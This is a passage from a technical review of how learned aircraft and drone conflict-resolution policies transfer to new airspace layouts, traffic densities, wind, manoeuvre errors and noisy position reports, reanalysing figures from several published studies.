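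A special rule for this layout let an aircraft leave the simulation early if it had lost separation and slowed to a stop. Aziz and Wei introduced the rule because some sets of random routes have no solution unless every aircraft hovers. A real air taxi that stopped would remain in the air as an obstacle, but an aircraft removed from the simulation adds no more time in loss of separation and can no longer have an NMAC. Both figures for this layout are therefore probably too low.

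Even with that rule, the transformer spent 83 seconds longer in loss of separation here than the attention-only network, a small difference compared with the variation between episodes. Its advantage on this measure disappeared in the layout that differed most from an orderly flow, but it still had fewer NMACs.

The three-layer transformer shows a transfer problem more clearly. In the training layouts, it had the least time in loss of separation of all the networks, 899 seconds. In the merge layout it had the most, 713 seconds, more than 20 times as long as the one-layer network. In the merge-and-crossing layout, its average number of NMACs rose to 0.073, from 0.040 in training, although that layout was easier for the other networks. Choosing the network with the least time in loss of separation during training would therefore have selected the one that transferred worst to the structured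 layouts. Aziz and Wei suggest that the larger networks needed more training or put too much weight on the reward for flying at the desired speed.

These results don't measure the overfitting that the three remedies are meant to correct, because Aziz and Wei tested no policy trained on a single fixed layout. They also don't say whether the attention-only network trained on the same random crossings, or with the same observation and reward. If all of these were the same, the comparison tests only the kind of network, not the value of varied training. If any of them differed, a difference in performance could have several causes.

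A direct test would train one copy of a network on a single fixed layout and another on random layouts, then run both in the same new sectors. A third copy, trained in those sectors, would show how well a policy could do there. The Delft density study made a similar comparison between a policy trained in sparse traffic and policies trained in dense traffic.

### Policies trained in a single sector

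In 2021, Guo and colleagues trained a speed policy for airliners in one sector, Case A, which had the simplest routes. They then ran it without further training in Cases B, C and D, where the routes and intersections were different and more complex. The policy's inputs included some information that can carry over to a new sector, such as each aircraft's distance to the intersection, and some that is tied to one sector, such as the aircraft's current location.

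The score is the number of aircraft, out of 30, that leave the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another. Averaged over 50 simulations, the policy scored 24.6 in Case B, 25.7 in Case C and 23.5 in Case D, so between 14% and 22% of the aircraft lost separation. When Brittain and colleagues trained and tested the same basic design within Case B, it scored about 30. Moving the policy to Case B therefore lowered the score by roughly five aircraft, though the two studies may have differed in other ways, such as traffic spacing. Random actions scored between 10 and 18 in the earlier study, so much of the policy's training still carried over.

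The 2021 study tested two ways to improve such a policy without retraining it. In the first, the program makes five copies of the observation and adds a different random error to each, up to a tenth of every input's full range. The policy picks an action for each copy, and the aircraft takes the most common one. In the second, called dropout, the program runs the policy five times on the unaltered observation, each time switching off a random fifth of the units in two of the network's layers. It then picks an action at random, weighted by how often each came up.

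| Sector | Policy alone | Randomised inputs | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| Case C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| Case D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Both methods helped in every sector, but combining them never improved on the better one alone. The gain was greatest in heavy traffic in Case C, where the combined method raised the score from 18.8 to 29.2. In Case D, almost four in 30 aircraft lost separation even with the best version.

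Adding errors to accurate data made the policy safer, possibly because its choices in an unfamiliar sector can depend on exact coordinates that had meaning only in Case A. A vote over slightly different inputs would cancel some of those accidental choices. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to better handling of uncertainty, but they didn't examine which decisions changed. They also report no scores for the modified policy in Case A, so the same methods might have helped there too.

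Fremond, Xu and Inalhan (2025), in *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, described a solver for urban airspace that runs on the ground and sends each aircraft a speed or a flight level. They built eight case studies, ranging from one intersection to several, and a ninth intended to cover every configuration that can arise in cruising flight. They then tested trained models on case studies used to train the other models, and concluded that the solver could adapt to different urban configurations.

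Cross-testing addresses the main weakness in Aziz and Wei's results. When several models run in the same case study, the difficulty is the same for all of them, and the model trained on that case provides the reference. Comparing a model trained on the ninth case with models trained on single cases can also show whether variety in training helps.

### Hiding the layout from the policy

Another way to handle a new layout is to divide it into pieces that resemble the training layout. Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, trained a policy with five aircraft in one straight corridor, a lane 200 m wide and up to 2 km long. The policy can turn the aircraft as well as change its speed. Its inputs include the aircraft's position within the corridor and the relative positions of the two nearest neighbours. When an aircraft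 leaves one corridor, the simulator supplies the entrance and direction of the next, so the policy handles a large network as a series of single corridors.

Researchers ran the policy without retraining it in four route layouts with 10 to 40 aircraft and measured how much of the time an aircraft was within 150 m of another.

| Layout | Corridors | Time within 150 m | Aircraft that completed their route |
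|---|---|---|---|
| One merge | 3 | 1.3–1.8% | 90–99% |
| Two merges in a row | 5 | 4.6–5.8% | 88–96% |
| Split, then merge | 6 | 0.5–1.0% | 98–99% |
| Combined network | 18 | 3.3–4.2% | 97–99% |

The size of the network affected performance less than how much traffic met at one point. The policies did worse in the five-corridor layout with two merges in a row than in the 18-corridor network. They did best when traffic was split before a merge, because only half as many aircraft reached the merge together. Losses of separation took up less than 5% of the time in the 18-corridor network, but more than 5% in the double merge with 30 and with 40 aircraft. This contradicts Aloor and colleagues' statement that the share stays below 5% even in congested, complex layouts.

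The policy is meant to smooth the flow of traffic ahead of a separate system that would prevent collisions, and each loss of separation is counted as a case where that system would have to intervene. The transfer worked well by that standard, but a policy that leaves aircraft too close for several percent of the time would be far from adequate as the only means of keeping them apart.

Aircraft that are free to turn can also overtake slower traffic. When Aloor and colleagues limited some aircraft to 140 knots and left the others at 175, the faster ones overtook in the gaps between corridors. In the study by Aziz and Wei, air taxis have to queue behind a slower aircraft on the same route. For the mixed fleet, Aloor and colleagues report that slightly fewer aircraft left the network per minute, but they do not report the time in loss of separation.

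They give no result for the new policy in the single corridor where it trained, so the table can't show how much performance it lost on other layouts. They refer instead to their previous study, *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026), which used wider corridors and a minimum distance of 300 m, so its figures aren't comparable with the newer ones. They can still be compared across layouts. With five aircraft, losses of separation took up 8% of the time in a single corridor, 6% in two consecutive corridors and 7% where the route forked. With ten aircraft, the figures were 14%, 17% and 12%, so doubling the traffic made more difference than changing the layout.

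## Wind, delayed manoeuvres and unknown intentions

The density and layout experiments changed the number of aircraft and their routes, but each aircraft still responded to commands as it had in training. Wind and delays change that response, and a nearby aircraft may also turn or climb without notice.

### An early test with wind, delays and position errors

In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, Badea, Groot and colleagues (2022) added several of these effects to a simulation of airliners. The researchers, from Delft and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used SAC to train one policy that steers each of ten aircraft to its own destination. The aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

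Every 5 seconds, the policy can change an aircraft's heading by up to 22.5° and its speed by up to 33 knots, as long as the speed stays between 400 and 500 knots. Its input is 14 numbers, none of which describe wind. Ten describe the two nearest aircraft, and the rest give the aircraft's own airspeed, its preferred airspeed and the direction of its destination. Routes and the shape of the airspace change at random in each episode.

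Badea and colleagues state that the airspace covered 125 to 250 square nautical miles. But the last aircraft took about 20 minutes to arrive, long enough to fly some 140 to 170 nautical miles. The airspace was therefore probably much larger than stated, so the traffic density is uncertain.

The simulator can add three disturbances:

- a uniform wind of 0 to 30 m/s, with a random speed and direction for each episode;
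- a delay of 0 to 3 seconds before an aircraft adopts a new heading and speed;
- an error of 0 to 500 m, in any direction, in the reported position of a surrounding aircraft.

Delays and position errors occur with a probability of either 50% or 100% at each step. The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

| Disturbance | Losses of separation per episode | Seconds until the last aircraft arrived |
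|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 1,240 |
| Position errors (50%) and wind | 0.48 | 1,244 |
| Position errors (100%) and wind | 0.79 | 1,254 |
| Delays (50%) | 0.78 | 1,242 |
| Delays (100%) | 0.83 | 1,219 |

Each row reports a separate policy trained with that row's delays or position errors. It is unclear whether the policies also trained with wind. One passage describes adding wind to the testing environment, while another implies that it was also present in training. Either way, no row shows how the policy trained without disturbances performs when they are introduced. The table measures how well a policy can learn to handle a known disturbance, which is easier than handling a new one.

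Chance could explain the small improvement in the second row. The averages correspond to 52 and 48 losses of separation in 100 episodes, and two equally good policies could easily differ by 10. Badea and colleagues suggest that position errors might help by making intruders appear closer, so that aircraft give way earlier, or by making a head-on encounter look slightly off-centre, so that it is easier to choose a side. The increases to about 80 in the other rows are larger than the expected variation between episodes, but separate training runs also add variation. Wind always appears together with position errors, so the table can't show what either did alone.

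The study includes one test of a policy outside its training conditions. When the policy trained without disturbances controlled 20 aircraft instead of 10, losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode. The unfamiliar traffic density had a far greater effect than any disturbance that policies had trained with.

The simulated aircraft also change heading and speed instantly. Badea and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to find the maximum potential of reinforcement learning. A real airliner flying at 450 knots in a 25° bank turns at about 1.1° per second, so a 22.5° turn takes about 20 seconds, or four of the policy's decision steps. The longest simulated delay is only 3 seconds and always ends before the next decision, so a simulated aircraft always finishes one command before the next arrives.

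A position error of 500 m is only about 5% of the minimum distance for airliners, but it would be several times the minimum distance for drones. Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used noise suited to drones in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* and found only a minor difference in safety between policies trained with and without the noise.

### Why a uniform wind is a weak test

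A uniform wind moves every aircraft by the same amount, so it often has no effect on whether two aircraft meet. Let u₁ and u₂ be their velocities through the air, and let w be the wind. Over the ground, the aircraft move at u₁ + w and u₂ + w. Their relative velocity is:

(u₁ + w) − (u₂ + w) = u₁ − u₂

The wind moves both aircraft equally, so if they hold their headings, the time and distance at their closest point of approach are the same in a 30 m/s wind as in still air.

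The policy trained by Badea and colleagues commands headings, so the wind can't change the relative motion of the aircraft between commands. The wind has an indirect effect because the destinations are fixed to the ground. When an aircraft drifts off its direct route, the policy has to turn it back, and those turns can alter later encounters.

Airliners usually follow a track over the ground, turning slightly into a crosswind to stay on it, so wind changes the time at which they reach a crossing. Suppose two aircraft fly at 250 m/s through the air, one eastbound and one northbound, each 75 km from the point where their routes cross. In still air, both arrive after 300 seconds and collide.

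With a 30 m/s wind from the west, the eastbound aircraft travels at 280 m/s over the ground and arrives after about 268 seconds. The northbound aircraft has to point about 7° to the left of its route, so its speed along the route drops to √(250² − 30²) ≈ 248 m/s and it arrives after about 302 seconds. The aircraft now pass 3.4 nautical miles apart, which is still a loss of separation but no longer a collision.

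The same wind can also create a conflict. If the eastbound aircraft started 88.2 km from the crossing instead of 75 km, the two aircraft would pass just over 5 nautical miles apart in still air but only 1.3 nautical miles apart in the wind.

Steady wind is a mild test if the policy receives velocities over the ground, because the usual closest-point calculation then includes the wind's effect. A policy that receives only airspeeds and headings might not account for it. Wind that varies with place, altitude or time, or that differs from the forecast, is harder to handle. If an aircraft flies 5 m/s slower over the ground than predicted, it is 1.5 km behind its predicted position after five minutes and 4.5 km behind after fifteen, which is almost half the minimum distance required between airliners.

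### Errors in predicting a trajectory

Wind is only one cause of trajectory prediction error, the difference between an aircraft's predicted and actual path. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) also lists the aircraft's mass, the operator's procedures and the pilot's intentions. Their team, which includes the UK air traffic control company NATS, built a simulator of the airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre to train and test AI controllers.

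Pepper and colleagues measured prediction errors for descending Boeing 737-800s over one week in July 2019. They compared BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance, with a version fitted to recorded flights in UK airspace. BADA's predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 1,009 feet per minute and the fitted model's by 566 feet per minute, even though both models used the instructions that controllers had actually given and a wind field reconstructed from observations. If it lasted one minute, BADA's average error would put the predicted altitude off by slightly more than 1,000 feet, the usual vertical minimum between airliners, and the fitted model's would put it off by more than half that.

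The London simulator reproduces some of this variation. It gives each aircraft a slightly different speed and a different climb or descent profile, based on patterns in recorded flights. A simulated pilot delays carrying out each instruction and can misinterpret it. An AI controller receives a wind forecast, but a separate, hidden wind moves the aircraft. This is a harder test than one uniform wind per episode, because the controller can't assume its forecast is correct.

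Pepper and colleagues warn that many learning methods memorise exact trajectories when trained in a deterministic simulator, where the same command always has the same result, and may then perform poorly in real traffic. They give this as a reason for their own simulator's design, not as an experimental finding. In trials in January and August 2025, assessors graded rules-based and optimisation-based controllers on exercises modelled on the training of human controllers. Researchers have also used the simulator to develop a reinforcement learning controller, but these trials did not include it.

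A resolver can also take prediction error into account. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) uses an ensemble forecast, which is a set of predictions of the same weather. The method calculates a trajectory for each predicted wind and uses the spread of trajectories to estimate the probability of a conflict. In the simplest version, if 7 of 35 forecasts put the aircraft closer than the minimum distance, the estimate would be 20%.

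*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole plans. Its planning agent, Mallard, simulates a proposed plan repeatedly with different samples of aircraft performance and environmental conditions. Each simulation runs for 15 minutes with no further instructions to the aircraft, so the plan must also remain safe if communications fail. A policy that maps observations directly to actions has no such check unless its designers add one.

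Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, measured how one kind of prediction error affects a learned resolver. Four to eight minutes before a conflict, their resolver plans a single detour for the ownship, which leaves its route at one point, flies to a second and then heads for its original exit from the area. The simulator adds a random error to both points before it evaluates the detour. The error tends to be larger when the ownship has further to fly to each point, so it affects prompt, short detours less than late or long ones.

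The tests covered error settings of 0, 2%, 5% and 10%, with 2 to 15 aircraft in the area. The table gives the success rates for the lowest and highest error settings and numbers of aircraft.

| Aircraft | No manoeuvre error | 10% manoeuvre error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 91% |
| 15 | 98% | 81% |

Increasing the number of aircraft from 2 to 15 lowered the success rate by about one percentage point without manoeuvre errors, but by about ten points with the largest errors. As the area fills, the places where the ownship can safely turn back towards its exit shrink into separate patches, and a small error can move the turning point out of a patch. Testing manoeuvre errors only in light traffic, or dense traffic only without errors, would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

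The 81% success rate may understate how often the manoeuvres kept aircraft separated, because Pham and colleagues also counted a manoeuvre as a failure if it was safe but took the aircraft too far from its route. However, their resolver had trained at all four error settings, and its observation included the current setting. A resolver in service would have to estimate the likely size of the errors, and its estimate could be wrong.

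A later journal paper from the same research, *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic*, reports success rates in dense traffic of at least 95% under low uncertainty and at least 87% under medium uncertainty. It also identifies uncertainty as the most important influence on performance.

### Turns, climbs and speed changes that nobody announced

Pham and colleagues added errors only to the ownship's manoeuvres, while the other aircraft flew straight paths. If another aircraft turns, climbs or changes speed, a resolver that assumes straight flight detects any resulting conflict only after the manoeuvre has begun.

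The time left to react depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose two airliners are flying side by side at 250 m/s, 10 nautical miles apart. They are not in conflict, but if one turns 30° towards the other, they lose separation about 77 seconds later. Climbs can leave less time. An aircraft that starts 2,000 feet directly below another and climbs at 2,000 feet per minute breaches the 1,000-foot minimum after 30 seconds. Speed changes usually leave more time. If an aircraft 6 nautical miles ahead slows by 20 knots, the one behind takes three minutes to close to 5 nautical miles.

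Flight plans and controllers' instructions reveal many of these manoeuvres in advance, so an observation could include an intruder's next turning point or assigned altitude. Badea and colleagues' observation includes an intruder's relative heading but not its destination. Their policy could still learn what its neighbours were likely to do, because every aircraft ran the same policy.

In close encounters, for example, that policy had a strong bias towards turning left. This is safe when both aircraft use the policy, because two aircraft that meet head-on move apart if both turn left. But the rules of the air require pilots to turn right in this situation. If one aircraft turns left and the other turns right, both move to the same side, so the bias could be dangerous near a human pilot.

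Fremond, Xu and colleagues tested intent more directly in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations* (2026), which simulates city traffic. A ground-based service sends instructions to drones and air taxis while non-cooperative aircraft, whose intent either stays the same (static) or changes (dynamic), fly nearby. The researchers compared a policy trained in ideal conditions with others trained with position errors, lost communications and sensor faults, a kind of comparison missing from the 2022 experiment.

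The most resilient policy, which was trained with several disturbances at once, had about a third as many critical safety violations as the one trained in ideal conditions. It still performed well when cooperative aircraft shared the airspace with non-cooperative ones whose intentions stayed fixed. It performed somewhat worse when all the traffic was non-cooperative and had changing intentions. Because the share of non-cooperative aircraft also rose in that case, the changing intentions may not be the only cause.

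Fremond and colleagues also simulated drones in the same airspace as airliners and light aircraft. They concluded that this mix of traffic remained hazardous with a ground-based resolver whose short look-ahead time left too little time to react. More training can improve the resolver's choice of manoeuvre, but it can't give the resolver more time to react.

### A learned avoidance system on a Cessna Caravan

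Any simulator also simplifies how the ownship flies. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a learned avoidance system that Boeing took from a simple simulator to a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan.

The network trained with PPO for about 100 million one-second steps, or three years of flying. The simulator treats each aircraft as a point moving in two dimensions. The ownship must stay at least 1,000 m from one intruder and then return to its route.

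The simulated aircraft is deliberately less agile than the real one. It turns at no more than 3° per second and slows at no more than 0.5 m/s², while the Caravan's limits are 5° per second and 0.8 m/s². The real aircraft should therefore be able to fly a path that works in the simulator, with some capacity left to correct errors.

Even with this margin, Osipychev and colleagues found that sending the network's commands straight to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations. The aircraft didn't respond exactly as the training model did, and successive commands from a learned policy are often not smooth.

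The solution was to have the network control a simulation of the encounter in the simple model first. The simulation generates 19 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, and adds a final waypoint from the original route, all in less than 60 milliseconds. The aircraft's existing controller, which was designed for that aircraft, then follows the waypoints and corrects for differences in position and arrival time.

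In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the system avoided the intruder and returned to the route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still consider the failure rate too high for the system to operate alone. They left the data from the 2021 live demonstration at Grant County International Airport in Washington State for a separate paper, so the 98% figure covers only simulations.

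Following the waypoints corrects errors in the ownship's motion, but not a wrong assumption about the intruder. In training, the intruder never reacted or changed its plans, and the network had perfect information about both aircraft. The planned path covers more than six minutes. If the intruder turned during that time, the ownship could follow its waypoints exactly and still lose separation.

The demonstration therefore included a separate monitor. In the layout shown in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the learned planner and a backup planner each propose a path. The monitor predicts how both aircraft will move, assesses the two paths and selects one. Cofer's examples include a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. A mathematical analysis of a network from the same project found cases in which the ownship did not turn away from an approaching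 intruder at the minimum distance.

The flights show that engineers can connect a learned planner to a real aircraft's navigation and control systems. They do not provide a failure rate for traffic that manoeuvres unexpectedly, and the monitor makes it harder to infer how well the network performs from the safety of the whole system.

Another automated Caravan has flown with technology from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. FLYING Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* reports that the system behaved differently in en-route airspace than in the terminal airspace around airports. This was a different avoidance system, but the result is a reason to test any resolver in each type of airspace where it will operate.

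If a separate controller flies the aircraft, it also has to cope with wind and errors in the aircraft model. Some researchers train networks for this task too. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a path-following controller for a small drone against an adversary, a second learner that altered the simulated aerodynamics to make the task difficult. Their controller was more robust than controllers trained with random variations.

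*Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions* (2025) found that stricter requirements for reaching waypoints during training improved performance in wind the most. Both studies tested how well a drone follows a route, not whether it avoids other aircraft.

### Training in two simulators

The Boeing team trained its network only in the simple model and relied on the aircraft's controller to compensate for the model's simplifications. Another option is to continue training in a more realistic simulator. Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025) tested this approach with five training algorithms in *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*. Each algorithm trained for a total of 3 million steps, split between a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one.

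SAC did best with the first 60% of its training steps in the simple simulator and the remaining 40% in the detailed one. Compared with training only in the detailed simulator, this raised its reward there by 24% and reduced training time by 20%. DDPG, which also stores and reuses old experience, did best with 40% of its steps in the simple simulator. Its reward rose by 37% and its training time fell by 16%.

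PPO and A2C, which learn only from fresh experience, gained little or did worse. Moec and colleagues suggest that stored experience may help a policy adjust to the change of simulator, because SAC and DDPG can still learn from a mixture of old and new data after the switch.

Every case used the same total number of training steps, so the gains for SAC and DDPG did not come from extra practice. They may arise because a policy learns the basics of avoidance more easily in a simple model and then needs fewer steps in the detailed simulator to adapt. The reported gains are in reward, not in losses of separation. The comparison also doesn't measure how much performance a policy loses when it moves to the detailed simulator without further training. That test would be closer to what happens when an aircraft meets conditions that its designers left out.

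Algorithms that need fresh experience may have to combine the simulators differently. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* proposes using both throughout training, with a small amount of data from the target environment and a large amount of low-fidelity simulation data that reduces the random variation in each update. The estimate remains unbiased, so errors in the low-fidelity simulator do not systematically push the policy in the wrong direction. This could suit aircraft, for which realistic data are expensive, but the method still needs some data from the target environment. For conflict resolution, collecting those data in real flight would mean letting a partly trained policy manoeuvre near other aircraft.

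## Noisy position reports, lost messages and unequipped aircraft

A resolver can choose a bad manoeuvre because its data are wrong, even if every aircraft flies as it did in training. A 15 m position error hardly matters between airliners, but it is almost a third of a 50 m separation limit between drones.

### How errors change a 60 m miss

The two drones in the earlier example approach each other at a combined 40 m/s and will pass 60 m apart in 25 seconds, so they are not in conflict under a 50 m limit. Suppose each drone's reported sideways position has a random error with a standard deviation of 11 m, so about two-thirds of reports are within 11 m of the truth. If the two errors are independent, the error in the relative position has a standard deviation of √(11² + 11²), or about 16 m. About 26% of single readings then show the drones passing less than 50 m apart, and the resolver reacts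 to a conflict that doesn't exist. If the drones will actually pass 40 m apart, about 26% of readings show them passing more than 50 m apart, and the resolver misses a real conflict.

Errors can also make an intruder appear on the wrong side. If the true offset is 10 m to the left, the intruder appears on the right in 26% of readings. A resolver that turns away from the reported side would then turn across the intruder's path.

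The effect of a velocity error grows with the time left before the closest point of approach. If the relative sideways velocity is wrong by 2 m/s, the predicted miss distance is wrong by 50 m when 25 seconds remain, so the 60 m miss could appear as 10 m or 110 m. When 10 seconds remain, the same error shifts the prediction by 20 m. A 16 m position error shifts it by 16 m regardless of the time left.

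A position report that is one second old places a 20 m/s intruder 20 m behind its true position. If the ownship flies head-on towards it at the same speed and its own position is also a second old, the calculated gap between the drones is wrong by 40 m. This error lies along the line of approach, so it barely affects the predicted miss distance, but the resolver has up to a second less to act than it calculates. When the two drones cross at right angles, an old report from the intruder alone changes the predicted miss distance by 14 m. If both positions are equally old and both drones fly straight, the errors cancel and the predicted miss distance is correct.

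### Air taxis over New York

*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2023) tested learned policies with noisy positions, aircraft that receive no traffic data, and aircraft that run no separation software. The simulated air taxis take over 5% of New York's taxi market. They fly between 29 landing sites along existing helicopter routes, in five lanes stacked 300 feet apart.

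Every 4 seconds, the policy can change an aircraft's speed, make it climb or descend, or do nothing. The observation includes each intruder's next five waypoints, so it shows planned turns before they begin. An NMAC is an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The risk ratio measures safety as the probability of an NMAC with the policy divided by the probability with no separation software. At a risk ratio of 0.05, there is one NMAC for every 20 that would otherwise occur. A ratio above 1 would mean the policy made the airspace more dangerous.

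Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden compared two policies. The older one uses the 2020 design by Brittain, Yang and Wei, which trains with PPO, and adds the ability to change altitude. The newer one uses a version of SAC. Both trained for 10,000 iterations, but the newer policy learned from 2.36 billion simulated steps and the older one from 256 million. Because SAC can reuse old experience, its training and simulations can run at the same time. The researchers evaluated both policies on 100 random three-hour periods of traffic.

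The position noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees in latitude and longitude and 100 feet in altitude. At New York, 0.0001 degrees is about 11 m of latitude or 8 m of longitude. The horizontal noise is mild, because the combined error of two aircraft is about a tenth of the 500-foot threshold.

The altitude noise is much more severe. If it affects both aircraft's reported altitudes, two aircraft at the same height appear at least 100 feet apart in almost half of single readings, and two aircraft in neighbouring lanes appear less than 100 feet apart in about one reading in 13.

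Both policies kept the risk ratio below 1, and the newer one was safer at every fleet size. The newer policy with noisy data was also safer than the older one with perfect data. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but a policy that starts out much safer can become much less safe with noise and still be safer than the other. The rise in the newer policy's own risk ratio with noise is a better measure, which the paper plots but does not state as a number.

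The newer policy's risk ratio levelled off at a fleet of 250 aircraft. This may be mostly because parking space at the landing sites limits traffic to about 200 aircraft operating at once, rather than because of the policy.

### Aircraft without reception or separation software

Two further tests used a fleet of 100 aircraft. In the reception test, each aircraft had a set probability of receiving its neighbours' positions. The simulator decided this once per flight, so an aircraft without reception observed no traffic from take-off to landing. In the equipage test, each aircraft had a set probability of running the separation policy, and the others kept to their planned speeds and altitudes.

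As fewer messages were received, the risk ratio rose for both policies, and the newer policy's advantage widened. In the equipage test, the newer policy was far safer when more than 75% of aircraft were equipped, but the older policy was safer at 75% or below. The newer policy's risk ratio was 0.05 when at least 95% of aircraft were equipped.

A small share of unequipped aircraft affects many encounters. The table shows the share of encounters with two, one or no equipped aircraft, assuming that any two aircraft are equally likely to meet.

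| Aircraft equipped | Both equipped | One equipped | Neither equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 75% | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

No policy can prevent an NMAC between two aircraft that don't run it. Under the table's assumption, the risk ratio therefore can't fall below about 0.06 at 75% equipage or 0.25 at 50%. At 95% this minimum is 0.0025, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from encounters in which at least one aircraft runs the policy.

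The 0.05 figure doesn't show how well the policy handles an unequipped aircraft. If all the preventable NMACs that remain at 95% equipage involve one unequipped aircraft, the policy fails to prevent half of the NMACs in such encounters. If the failures are spread evenly across all encounters, it fails to prevent about one in 20.

Aircraft without reception and unequipped aircraft both fly without reacting to traffic, so it is odd that the ranking changed in the equipage test but not in the reception test. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden suggest that the older policy may adapt better to unequipped aircraft, but that would not explain why it did worse when its neighbours had no reception.

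One difference is that an aircraft without reception still runs the policy, so it flies as it would in an empty sky. The newer policy had about nine times as much training data and may have adapted more closely to neighbours that fly this way. The paper does not report whether either policy was trained with unequipped aircraft. It also doesn't test a hand-written resolver, so it can't show whether MVP would have done better.

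### Drone policies trained with and without noise

In a 2025 study, Vlaskin and colleagues compared MVP with two learned drone policies that command speed and heading. They trained one policy with accurate positions and the other with Gaussian noise in the observed positions, meaning random errors that follow a bell curve. The two policies had similar numbers of losses of separation, and both had fewer than MVP.

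The researchers conclude that the learned policies are more robust to noise than MVP. A lower count with noise does not establish that alone, because a policy that also outperforms MVP with perfect data could lose as much performance to noise as MVP does.

Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues (2024), from the same group, tested MVP with noisy position reports in *Autonomous Separation in U-Space*. They simulated pairs of drones with a 50 m separation limit and a position accuracy of 30 m, meaning 95% of reports are within 30 m of the true position. They ran 500 encounters for each of 1,440 combinations of heading and intruder speed. MVP prevented an average of 98.5% of losses of separation. When it failed, the drones still passed about 44 m apart on average.

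MVP copes fairly well with noise because it pushes the drones away from each other's predicted paths. When two drones are on an exact collision course, noise makes the choice between left and right effectively random, and the next report can reverse it. But MVP's first manoeuvre increases the predicted miss distance, so later reports are less likely to show the intruder on the other side.

In 2025, Rahman and colleagues compared MVP with a method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to leave a conflict. When drones flew courses 2° apart with position noise, they missed each other by more than 50 m in over 98% of encounters with MVP, but in only about 4% with the smallest-change method.

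The 44 m average suggests that many of MVP's failures are shallow, and a slightly larger safety margin might prevent them. A learned policy could beat MVP just by keeping further away from other drones. To test this, researchers could run MVP with a limit of 60 or 70 m while still counting losses of separation at 50 m. If MVP then matched the learned policies without longer detours, their larger margin would explain their advantage.

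A wide margin could also explain why training with noise made so little difference. A policy that normally passes other drones at 80 or 100 m can tolerate position errors of 10 or 20 m, whether or not it trained with them.

Another possibility is that the noise was small compared with the separation limit. A position accuracy of 10 m corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 m in each direction, so most errors would be less than a tenth of a 50 m limit. At an accuracy of 30 m, the standard deviation is about 12 m, which would leave more room for training with noise to help.

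Independent errors also partly cancel over a series of decisions. If one report leads to a turn that is too far left, the next may lead to one that is too far right, and the drone's path roughly follows the average. The average of 16 independent errors has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single error. A policy can benefit from this even without remembering earlier reports.

The effect of noise may also depend on the type of manoeuvre. Vlaskin and colleagues found that their policies tended to change speed and stay on course. This leaves fewer left-or-right choices for noise to reverse, although noise can still affect whether a drone passes ahead of an intruder or behind it.

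These explanations lead to different predictions. If the noise was small, training with it should become more useful as the noise increases. If the policies keep wide margins, their passing distances should be large even with perfect data. If averaging over several reports reduces the errors, it should stop helping when the errors stay the same from one report to the next.

### Errors that persist

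Rahman and colleagues calculated the benefit of repeated position reports in a 2025 study. Their example is two drones that will pass 45 m apart, just inside a 50 m limit, with a position accuracy of 30 m. The resolver misses the conflict only if every report before the loss of separation shows no conflict. They calculated that the probability of this is 0.319% with a look-ahead time of 5 seconds and 0.025% with 7 seconds.

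These probabilities are probably too low. The researchers used a standard deviation of 6.1 m in each direction, but an accuracy of 30 m corresponds to 12.3 m. The table shows the results of repeating the calculation with the larger value, assuming one report per second. The last column shows what happens if each drone's error stays the same throughout the encounter.

| Look-ahead time | Published probability of missing the conflict | With a 12.3 m standard deviation | With the same error in every report |
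|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.319% | 1.1% | 39% |
| 6 s | 0.089% | 0.4% | 39% |
| 7 s | 0.025% | 0.2% | 39% |

Extra reports don't help if they all contain the same error. The drones in this example come only 5 m inside the limit, but a persistent error can also hide a more serious conflict. With a standard deviation of 12.3 m, a persistent error would make an exact collision course look like a miss of more than 50 m in about one encounter in 250. If the errors were independent, five successive reports would almost never all show such a miss.

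Some satellite positioning errors last for many reports. Atmospheric errors change over minutes, but they shift the reported positions of nearby drones by similar amounts, so they mostly cancel out of the drones' relative position. Signal reflections from a building can affect just one drone. An attacker who sends false satellite signals can also create a lasting error.

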